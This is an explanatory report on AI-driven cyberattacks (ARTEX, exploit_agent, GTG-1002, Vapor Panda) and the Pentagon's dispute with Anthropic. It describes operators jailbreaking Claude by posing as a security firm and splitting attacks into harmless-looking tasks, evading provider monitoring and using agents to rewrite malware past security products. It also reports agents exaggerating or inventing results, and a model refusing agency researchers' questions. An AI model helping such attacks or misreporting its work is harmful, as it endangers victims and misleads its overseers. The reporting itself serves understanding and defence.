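At least nine South Korean financial institutions reported attacks or were named as targets in local reports from late September. According to the FBI, the attacker took information about roughly 67,000 people. Shinhan Bank lost the most records, 25,727, which included customers' incomes and loan limits. The attacker got in through less prominent systems, such as a service loan brokers use to track their applications, and left the online banking systems alone.

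CrowdStrike learned a lot about this person from folders they had left open to the internet on their servers, which contained ARTEX settings and records of Claude Code sessions. In one session the attacker asked where stolen Korean data usually gets sold. In another they asked for a CV that presented the results of the attacks as security research. The CV described a 26-year-old from Guangdong, but its details were contradictory, and CrowdStrike couldn't establish that they belonged to the attacker. The man they pointed to reportedly said someone had stolen his identity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates*. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money.

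CrowdStrike also judged that the attacker had fairly limited technical skills but was effective anyway. Because CrowdStrike could read what the attacker had asked the software to do, this is some of the better evidence for the FBI's claim that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complicated operations, though it comes from only one attacker.

Nobody knows how many criminals use ARTEX. The FBI cites a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet in early November, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this doesn't show how many were used for crime. An earlier count by the security company Censys found 1,465 machines, of which 155 also ran at least one other program common in cyberattacks, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Some of those 155 may belong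 to honest testers, who use several of the same programs. Both counts would also miss careful criminals, who would keep their control pages off the public internet. Microsoft has seen criminals and Chinese and North Korean state hackers using ARTEX. One of the criminal groups, Storm-3358, operates from Cambodia and has attacked banks since October, if Freedom Bunker is right.

### The South Korean ring

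On 26 October, police in Seoul announced that they had caught seven people in a separate case. Police say the group attacked about 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026, including hospitals, universities and golf courses, and stole 8.2 million records (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*). The group is suspected of using AI tools against 60 of the organisations (The Korea Times, *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*, 2026).

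The alleged ringleader, 32, had no degree in computing but had worked as a penetration tester. Police believe he learned to hack from blogs and YouTube videos. An accomplice used the messaging app Telegram to recruit people to make "simple phone calls" for pay. The recruits rang employees of the hacked organisations, told them about the theft and pressed them to pay.

The group demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, or roughly $7,200 each. Only one paid, and it paid about $226, according to Cybernews' *High risk, no reward*, which cites the Korean broadcaster SBS.

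iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* says the group mostly used ARTEX. The two Korean newspapers mention AI tools without naming any. ARTEX did not exist for about the first ten months of the attacks, and police had caught six of the seven suspects by the end of September. But the ringleader reportedly began to use generative AI heavily in August, just after ARTEX came out, and this greatly increased the scale of the operation. So ARTEX could account for many of the 60 attacks with AI tools, but it can't account for the early ones. Without confirmation from the police, the connection is plausible and no more than that.

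Police began investigating in June after one victim complained, and they reached the ringleader on 15 October. The group had automated the break-ins but still had to contact victims and ask for money, which gave the police leads.

### What exploit_agent did without a person

The main new case in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, is a system called exploit_agent. Google's analysts found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. Its agents use several commercial models and others that run on the operator's own machines. When the makers of a popular web program publish a security fix, the agents work out what flaw it repairs, write an attack on that flaw and launch it. Websites that haven't yet installed the fix are vulnerable.

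The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The settings file contained comments in Russian. One described the system as a pilot, and another told the user to enter the passwords for the models in the file rather than in the chat. The second comment sounds like advice from a chatbot that was helping someone write the program, though this is a guess. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* warns that comments in Russian are not reliable evidence of where the operator comes from, and notes that Google did not say how many intrusions succeeded.

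Press reports disagree about how much of the crime exploit_agent automated. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack run "end-to-end" by AI, with no person involved at any stage. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* makes nearly as strong a claim. But both Otto and NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quote a narrower statement from Google, which said it had seen attackers "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop".

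After finding and exploiting a flaw to enter a network, an intruder must explore the network, keep access to it, take something valuable and, in most criminal cases, turn that into money. The server held scripts for some of these later steps, but a person could have started them. NDTV also notes that Google didn't establish that an attack written by exploit_agent led to the theft of the data on the server.

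Google's forecasts support the narrower reading. According to Journal de l'Économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé*, Google places the current threat at the fifth of seven stages and expects simple attacks by agents to need almost no people within one to three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in three to six months. These forecasts would make little sense if Google thought exploit_agent had already carried out a whole intrusion alone. The safest conclusion is that exploit_agent automated the break-in, which is new and serious, but that the rest of the crime may still have depended on a person.

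Google did encourage the broader reading. Its post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* asks readers to imagine a hacker that never sleeps, and promotes a Google product to defend against such attacks. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Amazon and Palo Alto Networks also sell security products, and much of the evidence about criminal agents comes from these companies. They have a commercial reason to make the threat sound new and urgent. They also see attacks that nobody else can, because they run the systems under attack or help the victims afterwards.

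The FBI is only partly independent of the security companies, since its alert relies on their research. The alert also contained at least one doubtful claim, that a breach of the software company ConnectWise, which Microsoft attributes to Chinese state-aligned hackers, enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. A later copy of the text, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), refers to attempted sign-ins instead. The losses at the Korean banks and the arrests in Seoul are firmer evidence because they don't depend on security companies' claims.

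### Builders and borrowers

Most of the attackers in these cases borrowed a scaffold that somebody else had written for security testing.

| Tool | Where it came from | Reported use in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | A Chinese security engineer, for authorised testing | South Korean banks and many other organisations |
| PentAGI | Security developers, for authorised testing | A modified copy scanned organisations in Asia for weaknesses |
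| Cairn | An open-source testing project | Aerospace companies in the United States |
| CyberStrikeAI | An open-source testing project | Schools and other educational institutions in Africa and Latin America |
| exploit_agent | Apparently its operator | French websites |

Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* dates the use of PentAGI from late August to early October 2026. OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, a Spanish report, covers the Cairn and CyberStrikeAI attacks and credits the security company Kaspersky with discovering the second. Some of these attackers may not have been criminals, since an aerospace company is an obvious target for spies.

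Criminals have long misused security tools. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that lets testers imitate an intruder, became popular with real intruders. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Straiker warned that the same could happen to Villager, a Chinese testing tool that used DeepSeek's models. People had downloaded it about 10,000 times in two months, according to TechRadar's *A mysterious Chinese AI pentesting tool has appeared online*. ARTEX supplies some of the knowledge that Cobalt Strike's users needed to have themselves.

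No known criminal in these cases trained their own model either. They used existing ones, and most didn't need to alter them. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' copies of ARTEX. These models were cheap and capable, and they didn't visibly refuse requests that looked like penetration testing. A model usually can't check whether the user making such a request has permission, so refusing every one would also block people trying to fix the flaws.

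Some sellers hide that they use other companies' models. Early in 2026, Google examined Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own model, and found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models.

The FBI dates malicious use of ARTEX to at least August, so attackers adopted it within a few weeks, and its publication clearly helped them. But if security developers stopped publishing such tools, a hospital that can't afford a professional tester might lose a way to find its weaknesses, and exploit_agent suggests that some attackers would write their own scaffold. A developer could instead require proof that the user controls a website before testing it, as some commercial scanners do. A determined user can delete that check from an open-source program, so it would stop only those who can't or won't edit the code. That might still be worth doing if criminals now include many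 people with limited skills.

### Stolen model access

Criminals also break into companies' cloud accounts to use large language models at the companies' expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled several such cases in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases they reached $1 million before anyone stopped them.

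Thieves resell much of this access through underground shops for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Buyers pay less than the full price and don't have to open an account in their own name. If the model's owner notices the abuse, it can only close the victim's account. Closing accounts is therefore a weaker punishment than it was for GTG-2002, though it still interrupts the buyer's work. In one case, a network of hijacked computers used stolen credentials to make millions of requests to models, but the credentials stopped working after about 24 hours.

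Amazon described groups with links to China that used ARTEX to look for credentials for commercial models, then used the stolen credentials to pay for the models that searched for more. These agents may cover their own costs more easily than Automaton's, because they steal the model access they need to keep running. Amazon's evidence came from decoy systems that recorded the agents' activity between 3 October and 5 November. Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved, and it couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other systems. People still ran these operations and chose their purpose.

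### What makes an attack worth the cost

A criminal who depends on payments will tend to attack when the expected profit from a target is above zero:

expected profit = pR − c

Here p is the chance that the victim pays, R is the payment and c is the cost of the attack. Suppose one in a hundred small businesses pays $2,000, so the average target brings in $20. If breaking in takes $500 worth of a skilled hacker's time, the criminal loses an average of $480 per target. If an agent does it for $4, the criminal makes an average of $16 per target, or $16,000 from a thousand businesses. These figures are mostly invented, but the $4 is close to the figure in one case, in which a lone operator reportedly attacked more than 1,200 websites for about $5,000 in model fees.

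Agents therefore put at risk small organisations that weren't previously worth a skilled person's time. The Korean ring's targets included golf courses and private academies, although most of its methods are not public. In large organisations, the FBI says ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services, which are dull to check by hand when there are hundreds of them.

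An agent can also replace a skilled partner, who would want a share of the money and might talk to the police. The leader of the Korean ring seems to have provided the technical skill himself, with help from AI, and the group looked for outsiders to make phone calls. GTG-2002 apparently worked alone.

Getting paid is harder to automate. The Korean ring's single payment comes to about $2.50 for each organisation it attacked. That wouldn't have covered the lone operator's $4 a site, let alone the cost of the callers. Cheaper break-ins don't help much when victims refuse to pay, so criminals have a reason to steal things they can use or sell without the victim's cooperation, such as payment cards or credentials for AI models. Journal de l'Économie reports that autonomous agents stole 600,000 cards from online shops in September. It is unclear whether the same lone operator was responsible.

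### Why a criminal wants an agent that obeys

Criminals have strong reasons to remove a model's refusals and to avoid monitoring by its owner, but much less reason to give up their own control. An agent that gets into a police or hospital network could attract far more attention than the operator wanted, and one that ignores an order to stop could keep leaving evidence after the operator has decided to disappear.

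Current tools are bad at avoiding detection. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached the same conclusion, adding that they interact with almost everything they find. Microsoft says that, by default, ARTEX does not try to hide its activity. This may not matter for a quick theft, since the FBI warns that an attack can be over before defenders have coordinated a response. But an attacker who wants to stay inside a company's network for weeks needs an agent that does less and works more slowly. Google and the British agency both expect future tools to be stealthier.

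Criminals also need honest reports from their agents. Amazon couldn't confirm the agents' claims of success, and the agents' operators may have the same trouble. When the makers of PHP, a language many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared online. Most were useless, and AI probably wrote most of them. An operator who believes a false claim of success may threaten a company without having stolen anything from it.

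So a typical criminal wants an agent that never refuses and has no outside monitoring, but that stays under its owner's control, keeps to its targets and has a working off switch. Criminals therefore share some interests with cautious developers, though for selfish reasons.

But attacking in bulk pushes criminals to let their agents make more decisions alone, because nobody can approve every step against 1,200 websites. The operator in the Unit 42 case even let the agent choose the victims. A careless criminal could lose control of such an agent by accident. Something similar happened in 1988, when a self-copying program released by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. By the time he tried to send out instructions for stopping it, many of the machines that needed them were offline.

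## State hackers: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Intelligence services break into many of the same networks as criminals, often with the same tools, but they usually want information rather than money and can wait years for it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it later named GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic spent ten days tracing and closing the group's accounts, and confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

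### What the agent did and what people decided

GTG-1002 wrote a scaffold that ran several copies of Claude at once and connected them to security-testing tools that anyone can download. Claude would normally refuse to break into a stranger's network, so the operators claimed to work for a legitimate security company and gave Claude small jobs that looked harmless on their own.

| Stage | What the agent did | What people decided |
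|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Looking for weaknesses | Surveyed several targets at once | Whether to start an attack |
| Moving through a network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | What to take and keep |
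| Handing over | Wrote records of the whole operation | Apparently, which other teams should take over the access |

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person spent 2–10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, it worked on a database for two to six hours, and a person spent 5–20 minutes reviewing the results. People accounted for only about 3–5% of the time in these examples. Their share of the whole campaign was higher, presumably because they also had to choose the targets and build the scaffold.

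Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. It couldn't see people planning the campaign or checking the results elsewhere, so the human share of the work may have been larger than estimated. People can also do little of the work and still control a campaign by deciding which steps go ahead.

GTG-1002's agent was only partly unrestricted. The operators got past Claude's refusals and, for a while, Anthropic's monitoring, but they added their own approval steps. These steps protected the operators from the agent's mistakes but did not protect the victims.

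The operators had to check everything Claude produced, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered the need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors are a bigger problem for spies than for criminals, who only lose time on a false password, because an invented secret could end up in a briefing for a minister.

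### The missing evidence

Critics complained that Anthropic had published very little that outsiders could check. Its report listed no "indicators of compromise", such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints an attacker used, which security companies usually publish so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. The report also didn't name the victims or explain why Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, and it included no response from the Chinese government. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said the attack peaked at "thousands of requests per second". The attack had actually made thousands of requests in total at its peak, often several per second.

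The lack of published file fingerprints is easier to excuse, because GTG-1002 mostly used common tools and fingerprints might not have identified it. Anthropic also said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Anthropic had mixed motives. In its report, it recommended using AI for defence, which it sells, but it also admitted that spies had tricked its own product into helping them and had launched their campaign before anyone noticed. It seems very likely that the campaign took place, but the claims about the exact share of work done by AI and the link to the Chinese state depend much more on trusting Anthropic.

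Anthropic does not seem to have answered the critics directly, but it published more detail about its next big espionage case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise for GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking operation. Anthropic connects the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. The same report calls GTG-1002's sponsor "suspected", which is weaker than the 2025 wording, though this may just be loose phrasing.

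Anthropic also says that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigates. The report covers only the most notable cases, so this doesn't mean most attackers work this way. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises broader Anthropic data on 832 accounts, of which 67.3% used AI to write malicious software and only 6.5% used it to help move through a network they had broken into. The firm adds that capable attackers may avoid Anthropic by choosing models that nobody monitors.

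### Chinese groups in 2026

Google caught a China-linked espionage group using its Gemini model to design an automated attack system. The group was still trying to build it when Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, Google reported evidence that a China-linked group was building its own attack framework, likely for espionage. It is unclear whether this was the same group, and neither finding shows that an attack system worked.

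There is much more evidence about Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021. It began using ARTEX on 17 October 2026 and within 11 days had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek's models. It also says CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which a person gave ARTEX instructions in Chinese at decision points. So people still made the important decisions, as they had in GTG-1002.

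CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, about 4% of the targets. According to the little-known site The Vanguard USA, CrowdStrike gave the news site CyberScoop a higher figure of about 140, or 70%. That figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in. The true success rate could lie anywhere between 4% and 70%.

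The gain in speed is clearer. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work against hacking groups, said an intruder typing by hand can enter up to 40 commands an hour, whereas Vapor Panda's agents could exceed 1,500. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* quotes him as saying the group was already sophisticated and AI let it target hundreds of organisations at once.

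Unlike Anthropic in 2025, CrowdStrike published indicators of compromise, as National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* notes. This lets outsiders check at least part of CrowdStrike's account. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Microsoft has separately reported that another China-aligned group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX and in several cases gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is easier to believe now that other companies have described similar operations.

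### North Korea and the Binance theft

North Korean hackers often want money because sanctions leave their government short of foreign currency. Around 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it also holds responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

North Korea denied involvement, and Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the accusation "a trite provocation", according to Associated Press' *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack and Criticizes FBI Probe* (2026). President Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea," but added that investigators might still conclude that it was. Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026) reports that the FBI said it had observed the group converting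 the stolen assets. That claim is more specific than a general suspicion, but outsiders can't see all the evidence behind it.

The theft is weak evidence of North Korean AI agents in any case. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes a campaign that began in June with an engineer's computer. In September the attackers posed as company executives and tricked another employee into downloading a malicious coding assignment. They then used that employee's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over two more engineers' machines. In this account, the attackers relied on patience, deception and the company's own AI tool, and nothing they did required an autonomous agent of their own.

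Google found something similar in a suspected North Korean group's attacks on other cryptocurrency firms. Help Net Security reports that the group's fake recruiters used AI-generated photographs, and that once inside a company, the attackers changed settings so that starting Claude Code would also install their malware. Microsoft has seen North Korean state hackers using ARTEX, but the evidence for largely autonomous operations is much stronger for China.

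Stealing cryptocurrency also avoids the South Korean ring's problem of getting victims to pay. Binance says it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which would still leave the thieves with roughly $3.5 billion.

### What a spy wants from an agent

Most spies want to stay inside a network after breaking in. Ward, in *China-linked hackers targeting UK infrastructure within days of vulnerabilities being exposed*, describes one intruder who kept access for 22 months. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of noticing an intruder each day. A thief who needs one day has a 99% chance of finishing unnoticed, but a spy has about a one in 800 chance of lasting 22 months. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the spy would have to cut the daily risk of being noticed to about 0.1%.

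Current agents are badly suited to this, since 1,500 commands an hour leave far more traces than 40. One solution is to use an agent for only part of the job. Kaspersky described Chinese-speaking attackers who broke into an educational network by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an agent, which gained control of the network's main administrator accounts within three to four days. Kaspersky did not link them to any known group, so they may not have worked for a state. GTG-1002 seems to have worked in the opposite order, using its agent to break in and then passing the access to other teams for a longer stay.

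Agents can also help hackers avoid detection. GTG-20006 used them to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. According to Anthropic, the human operator stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions. But evading a known security product is easier than evading a person who is actively looking, and GTG-20006 still got caught.

Spies also have reason to want autonomy because they steal far more than they can read. GTG-20006 took hundreds of gigabytes. According to am730's *Google威脅情報報告*, a Hong Kong report, Google found China-linked attackers using language models to turn stolen data into finished intelligence. An agency can do this on its own computers, where an agent can work all night without alerting the victim. This is probably the safest task for an agency to automate, as long as someone catches anything the agent makes up.

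If a bank thief and a state's hackers both download ARTEX, investigators can no longer tell them apart by their choice of tool. Anthropic now thinks that sophistication isn't a reliable sign of who is behind an operation either, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. A state can therefore pass off its operations as the work of individuals.

But agents also leave records that others can read. GTG-1002's requests passed through an American company's servers, so the company could review them, and CrowdStrike could read Vapor Panda's instructions to its agents. An agent that attacks the wrong target could also embarrass a government more than it would a criminal. If it disabled a hospital while looking for diplomatic cables, the government might face sanctions or retaliation. An intelligence service therefore has good reason to keep requiring approval for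 the most serious actions, even when it removes every limit that protects the victim.

### What a government can provide

A government can pay experts to do this work for years. CrowdStrike believes with high confidence that China-linked groups have resources dedicated to monitoring newly published software flaws and quickly turning them into attacks. It also expects another Chinese espionage group, Warp Panda, to keep operating in the long term because it has extensive resources and a mandate to collect intelligence, according to TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike Identifies New China-Nexus Espionage Actor*. Hackers who work for their own government also have little to fear from the local police, and the Seoul police who could arrest the South Korean ring have no way to arrest someone in Pyongyang.

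Old stolen files can also become useful again. In one Vapor Panda operation, a person gave the agent data stolen from a Greek government mail server in 2022 and a key reportedly from a 2024 email leak. The agent used them to read mailboxes and reach the internal network. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects this operation to a break-in at Greece's foreign ministry, which the head of the national cybersecurity authority attributed to a known Chinese group. The connection is plausible but unconfirmed, because CrowdStrike did not name the targeted organisation.

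Domestic models may be the most important advantage. Anthropic could cut GTG-1002 off from Claude by closing its accounts, but it can't do that to a group using DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a group with enough hardware can run the model without an account with anyone. Korea JoongAng Daily suggests that Vapor Panda may have run models on its own machines to save money. The planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion, which would cost between $140 and $35,000 at the prices underground shops charge for stolen access.

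Chinese models may also owe some of their ability to American ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese companies it competes with, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of copying Claude's abilities. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*. Distillation reproduces some of a model's abilities without giving anyone its weights, so these accusations are not evidence that an intelligence service has stolen a frontier model.

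There is also no evidence that any of these hacking groups trained a powerful model. GTG-1002 built a scaffold around a model that an American company had trained, and Vapor Panda downloaded even the scaffold. This is the least expensive way to build an agent, although both groups did it with unusual skill and resources. Their success is weak evidence of what their governments could train, because a hacking unit can work with a few experts and rented servers, while a frontier model needs data centres full of advanced chips. If the FBI is right about Binance, North Korea has billions of dollars to spend, but it can't legally buy those chips.

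## Governments as customers: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

GTG-1002's operators had to lie to Claude to get around its limits, but a government that buys AI openly can ask the developer to lift them. In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to do so. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by shutting Anthropic out of military work, and the two sides were still in court in November 2026.

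### The demand and the refusal

The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the resulting lawsuits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out the two disputed uses.

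The department then wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for three million staff, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Soon after, in a strategy memo dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as essential in the second.

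The two limits were only promises, because once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see users' requests, alter the model or shut it down. The department could have broken the terms without Anthropic noticing, so the dispute was more about permission than engineering.

### Who should decide what the military does

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses the head of a software company. An army would also struggle to plan around different rules from each supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may decline government business. But he argues that it can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

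Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, had a more practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under fire would reasonably see it as dangerous. Amodei later denied ever wanting a role in operational decisions.

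Officials also said they didn't want the two disputed uses. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military does not want autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's terms would have barely limited what the department planned to do. But a buyer can reasonably object to a restriction it has no plans to break, because its plans may change in a war.

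Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and he offered to help improve them. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. That mattered less when an analyst had to piece together each person's life by hand, but an AI system could do it for millions of people. A contract that permits everything lawful would therefore permit uses that legislators may never have considered.

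The reliability argument is easier to test. The department evaluates each model before using it, so it could measure how often Claude picks the wrong target and compare that with trained soldiers' error rate. The surveillance argument is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a weaker reason for a company to have the final say. But a company that won't sell something doesn't stop the government from buying it elsewhere. Both sides accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. They disagreed about whether the government could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

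### The punishment and the two court rulings

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A government lawyer conceded in March that this announcement had no legal effect, according to S&P Global.

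The formal measures were narrower. On 3 March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let it exclude suppliers from government systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation in the letter Anthropic received covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. The department was also still negotiating. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

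Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and won one case and lost the other.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the government unlawfully punish speech? | Yes | No |
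| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts disagreed about free speech, but less about Anthropic's intentions. In California, Judge Rita Lin found no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute this finding. The majority thought it was enough that Claude might fail when the military needed it. As evidence, they cited an occasion when Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency.

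That standard could apply to almost any supplier, because no language model is fully predictable. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent. The majority's ruling makes more sense as reluctance to second-guess the military during a war. When the same court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

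On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

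The second designation stands for now. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two described in the California ruling.

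Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to the Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, published by Adevărul. A smaller company with fewer private customers might have given in to the Pentagon.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions as Anthropic and adds a third on high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes". It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this clause adds no requirement for human control beyond those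 rules.

OpenAI says it is protected against later changes to the rules because the contract refers to them as they exist today. The published wording cites a dated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it contains no explicit statement that the old rules would continue to apply.

On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from private companies. Such tracking was Amodei's main example of a lawful use that worried him. The department therefore accepted a written limit quite close to one it had pressed Anthropic to drop, although the word "deliberate" leaves room for monitoring that happens as a by-product of something else.

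OpenAI also relies on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company operates its own filters, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. Anthropic had stricter wording but no way to check whether the military followed it, so it isn't obvious which company restricts the military more. OpenAI's claim that a cloud model can't power fully autonomous weapons seems too strong, since a model in a data centre can send commands to a drone as long as the connection holds. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had offered the public no proof that its limits would work.

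The department had other possible suppliers and needed only one to agree. In January, Annett and Giordano (2026) noted in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that there were plans to put Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, on classified and unclassified networks.

If the Pentagon punishes a developer for refusing its demands, other developers may become more willing to comply. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argued that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

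### Speed and fear of a rival

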